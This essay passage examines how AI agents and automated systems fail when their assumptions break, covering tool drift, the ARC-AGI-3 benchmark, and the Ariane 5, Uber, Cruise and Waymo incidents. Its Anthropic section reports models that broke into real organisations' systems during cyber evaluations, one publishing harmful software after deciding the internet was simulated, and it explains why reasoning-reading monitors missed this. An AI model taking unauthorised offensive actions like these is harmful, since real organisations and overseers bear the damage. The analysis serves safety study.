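Programs that offer tools to an agent come with text that names each tool and the information it requires, and developers revise this text over time. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on revisions that don't change what a tool does, such as renaming a parameter. Software that repaired the model's requests raised its accuracy from 71.7 to 81.3 per cent on one set of examples and from 58.0 to 80.5 per cent on another, without breaking any request that was already correct.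 Most of the model's mistakes were of a kind that an automatic check could detect, so the model doesn't have to notice them itself.

A check of this kind can detect a malformed request but not a well-formed answer that is false. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan introduced faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The zero counts from the log files were also plausible. To question them, an agent needs to know that a working system's logs almost always contain informational messages, and to think of that when it sees the result.

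If an agent keeps a memory between sessions, its record of how a tool worked last month may contradict the tool's current description. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists adaptation under these conditions among the things researchers had not yet tested.

An agent's assumption about the current date can become false in the same way. A model's training text ends at some point, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. An agent asked to install the newest version of a program might pick the newest one mentioned in its training data. The old version installs and runs, so no error appears. The agent could check the computer's clock or look up the list of releases, but it would first have to suspect that its knowledge was old. Putting the date in the instructions is easy and removes part of the problem, much as AGNI's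 disclosed condition does, but the agent still has to work out which of its beliefs are out of date.

### Games without instructions

In AGNI, the agent knows how terminals normally work, but one thing it relies on is false. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple visual games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a test of exploring, forming a model of the game, inferring the goal and planning. Noticing that an old rule has stopped working is not the main difficulty, because the player starts without any established rules.

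*VISTA* (2026) explains that the score gives an agent full credit for a level if it needs no more actions than the human baseline, partial credit if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. An agent could therefore score 8 per cent by slowly finishing the first levels of many games, without solving 8 per cent of the games.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory:

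| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI's own, with two extra settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

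The early failures resemble those in AGNI more than the test's design would suggest, because the models brought their own assumptions to the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and found that both models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and used its actions to test rules that did not apply.

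Success could also reinforce a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while relying on a mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model never gave up that theory, as though the first win, which was partly luck, had confirmed it.

Memory explains part of the rise in scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. An agent that forgets why it made a move will struggle to notice that the result contradicts its theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain, but the rise from 7.8 to 38.3 is nearly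 fivefold, so the two gains may not have been measured on the same set of games.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores show the same effect. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. Both scores are legitimate, but only the standard harness's 62.7 per cent can be compared directly with other results from that harness. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. Such harnesses mislead because a high score on one game may not carry over to another. The Decoder reported at the launch that one built by hand scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

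Practice with the format may also account for some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark became public. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and did worse than it when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained on similar puzzles, and nobody has reported a Witness score for GPT-6 Astra in the same comparison.

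Even so, Astra's result is a real change from the spring. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The human median comes from tests of about 500 members of the public and counts only those who finished the level. In a third setup, Astra could write and run programs, and for a maze game it wrote one that compared its predictions with what it observed. Astra added this form of execution monitoring itself, whereas PLANEX's designers had to build it in.

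The games make this kind of monitoring easy because, as in WorldCloner's test worlds, nothing fails by chance. ARC Prize itself says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is also weak evidence of how well an agent will cope when AGNI breaks its assumptions. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 but completed 74.5 per cent of AGNI's changed tasks in the first set, because it knew a lot about terminals and had to correct only one belief. Astra may have the opposite advantage, since a player who is told nothing knows that it has to work everything out. An agent has no such warning when a search that has always worked before returns three zeros.

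## What has happened when assumptions failed in deployed systems?

AGNI's researchers know which assumption they have broken, but when a deployed system fails, investigators have to work that out from recorded data. Often the sensors had worked, and the system already had the evidence it needed.

### Ariane 5: two healthy units that shut themselves down

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4 and assumed that one number, related to horizontal velocity, would always fit into 16 bits of memory, which can hold values up to 32,767.

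The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to two identical units, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of their software aligned the measurements before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let staff restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the team kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

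Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. When a number that depended on this velocity grew too large, the standby unit registered an error and shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engines to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

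The units had measured the velocity correctly, and their software had detected that a value exceeded its limit. The rocket was destroyed because the specification required a unit to respond to any error by reporting it, storing the details and stopping its processor. Stopping makes sense after a random hardware fault, when the other unit can take over, but it doesn't help with a design error, because both units run the same program. A stopped unit also couldn't restart, since recalculating the rocket's orientation in flight is too difficult. The board concluded that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

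Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. For the velocity number, that was true only on Ariane 4's flight path. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the units' specification, and the full simulations used a software model instead of the real units. When investigators ran the real software with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way.

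The board recommended that engineers identify and check every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives. Such a list is long but finite, unlike a list of everything that can go wrong with a boat.

### Uber: losing track of a moving person

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the car's software recorded.

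The software assigned each object it detected to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along it. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
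|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. That gap explains only part of the failure, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The software also relied on a more basic assumption, that an object's past positions no longer mattered once its class changed.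 A few consecutive positions would have shown that Herzberg was moving across the road, however the software classified her.

The recorded speeds show that an earlier prediction could have saved her. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was just over 20 metres away.

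The software also delayed emergency braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator during the delay. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. By the end of that second, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow down gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

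This arrangement relied on the operator to deal with any real emergency, but she had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it cannot avoid a collision. Fortune reported Uber's claim that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers already knew the details of this crash, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

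### Cruise: the right response to the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car before the first collision. The taxi slowed slightly just before it hit her, and then stopped.

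But the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the taxi, so the taxi pulled over to the outermost lane instead of staying where it was. The woman was still underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries, which she survived.

Pulling over assumes that moving the car is safer than leaving it in traffic. That is usually true after a side collision, but not when someone is under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led to the robotaxi's decision to pull over. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

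The taxi detected that something was wrong, since it registered a collision and responded, but it misidentified what had happened. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would suspect that she was under the car. That suspicion requires only the expectation that a person who disappears from view is still somewhere nearby, not any special knowledge of driving. The tests with hidden balls measure whether video models have the same expectation.

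Most of what is public about the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise paid for. The company released Exponent's analysis together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Koopman's (2024) separate analysis relies on the same material, so it cannot independently confirm the facts.

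Cruise acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had failed to tell officials. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that the taxi had moved forward and dragged the woman.

### Waymo: too many requests at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo's driverless taxis had instructions to treat an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

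Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

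The cars had recognised the dark signals and could generally handle them. The assumption that failed was that the company would only have to help a few cars at the same time. This is reasonable when each car has a different problem, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, then after an hour 120 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the real figures could be quite different.

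According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, some waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote help system treats every car as a separate case.

Waymo temporarily stopped the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it helps less with other events that could stop many cars at once, such as an earthquake or a failure of the mobile phone network.

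### Anthropic: models that treated the internet as a simulation

To test how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, Anthropic gives them exercises with fictional targets, in which a model has to find a piece of hidden information on another machine. In 2026, four models broke into the systems of real organisations during these exercises. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then added a fourth case and a longer analysis in September.

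The instructions told every model that it was working in a simulation without internet access. But the exercises, built by an outside company, were misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet. The instructions also did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | How it interpreted the real system | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took another organisation's machine for part of the exercise | Broke in after failing to end the task |
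| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was a permitted target | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet but concluded that it was simulated | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | Thought it had a copy of the whole internet, then realised that its target was real | Broke in, then stopped |

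The Opus 4.7 case did the most serious damage, according to Anthropic. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model obtained several hundred rows from that company's database. The model had correctly identified the company as real, but it also needed to check whether anyone had authorised the attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model continued much less often.

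Early on, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that certified its secure connections, and partly because the date was 2026. The date was correct, but it probably seemed wrong to a model whose training text ended earlier. When real computers began installing the software, the model took them for part of the exercise too.

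A perfect copy of the internet would look the same as the real one, so a model that assumes it is working in a copy can explain away almost anything it sees. The internal research model gave up this assumption only after finding that the machine it had broken into belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise. Even that may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

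In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the misconfiguration and on the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time, were much more likely to treat them as signs of a real system. When Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

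These experiments suggest that the model would have acted much the same whether or not it fully believed it was in a simulation. If so, better detection alone would not have prevented the attack. The misleading instructions also cannot be the only cause, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

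In the Opus 4.6 case, SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally made its proper target unreachable and tried eight times to leave the task. The exercise gave it no way to stop, so the model looked for another way to complete the exercise. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others, though it has studied this one less closely.

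People were slow to notice these attacks. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, but Anthropic did not begin its search until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January case, which turned up in August. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity.

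One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case as well. It reads a model's written reasoning, which led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was being done. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of events can adopt the system's mistaken assumptions. Another monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour from the Mythos 5 case in Anthropic's tests.

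In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that an exercise is cut off from the internet and that a model can solve it. It also asks them to state limits as instructions instead of facts. If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may draw the wrong conclusions from it.

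In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so roughly 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. This makes the 30 per cent figure difficult to interpret, because the test cannot show what they would have done on the real internet.

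Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. The Straits Times reported in September that Anthropic had engaged METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate for an initial eight weeks (*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

### Does driving need common sense?

Brachman and Levesque think driving requires common sense, because unusual events interrupt its routine. A self-driving car will also meet situations that its designers and training data did not cover, as in the Cruise crash. The software had a procedure for collisions but did not account for where the woman it had hit had gone.

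One reply is that a company can keep its cars away from most unusual situations, get people to help with the rest, and retrain the software after each mistake. It keeps the cars away from these situations by defining an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

Surprises can still happen within the domain. Uber's software could start only on roads that the company had mapped, and Uber ruled out motorways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 mph. Herzberg died on a dry, mapped road within all those limits. A company cannot stop people from crossing ordinary streets in unexpected places. The map was also the only limit that Uber's software enforced. The operator was responsible for noticing bad weather, so the car could have left its domain without any warning from the software.

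Remote help works only if the car requests it and can safely wait for an answer. Uber's software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds in advance, which was too late to request help. Cruise's software had misidentified the type of collision, and nothing prompts a car to request help when its software is confident in a wrong conclusion. Waymo's cars did request help and could wait safely in most cases, but they obstructed traffic while they waited.

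Retraining usually fixes a fault only after the fault has caused trouble. But one car's mistake can lead to an improvement in every car, while a human driver learns little from a stranger's crash.

Crash records are the best evidence that these measures can be enough for safe driving. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, including crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower.

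Waymo researchers wrote the paper, although they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with a federal regulator. The data end in January 2025, before the power cut. Crash rates also leave out much of what went wrong that day, since a car that blocks a street for ten minutes without hitting anything isn't included.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that a car without human-like common sense must be more dangerous than a human driver, but they don't show that driving requires no common sense. McCarthy said MYCIN could manage without common sense because the physician was supposed to supply it. Waymo's remote staff have a similar role, as do the managers who decided to take the cars off the road during the power cut.

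Outsiders can't easily judge how much Waymo's cars still depend on the people who answer their requests for help. They would need Waymo to publish how often its cars request help, how often the response changes what the cars do, and what happens when no response comes. If requests became very rare while the crash rate stayed low, it would be hard to argue that driving needs a kind of common sense that the software lacks.
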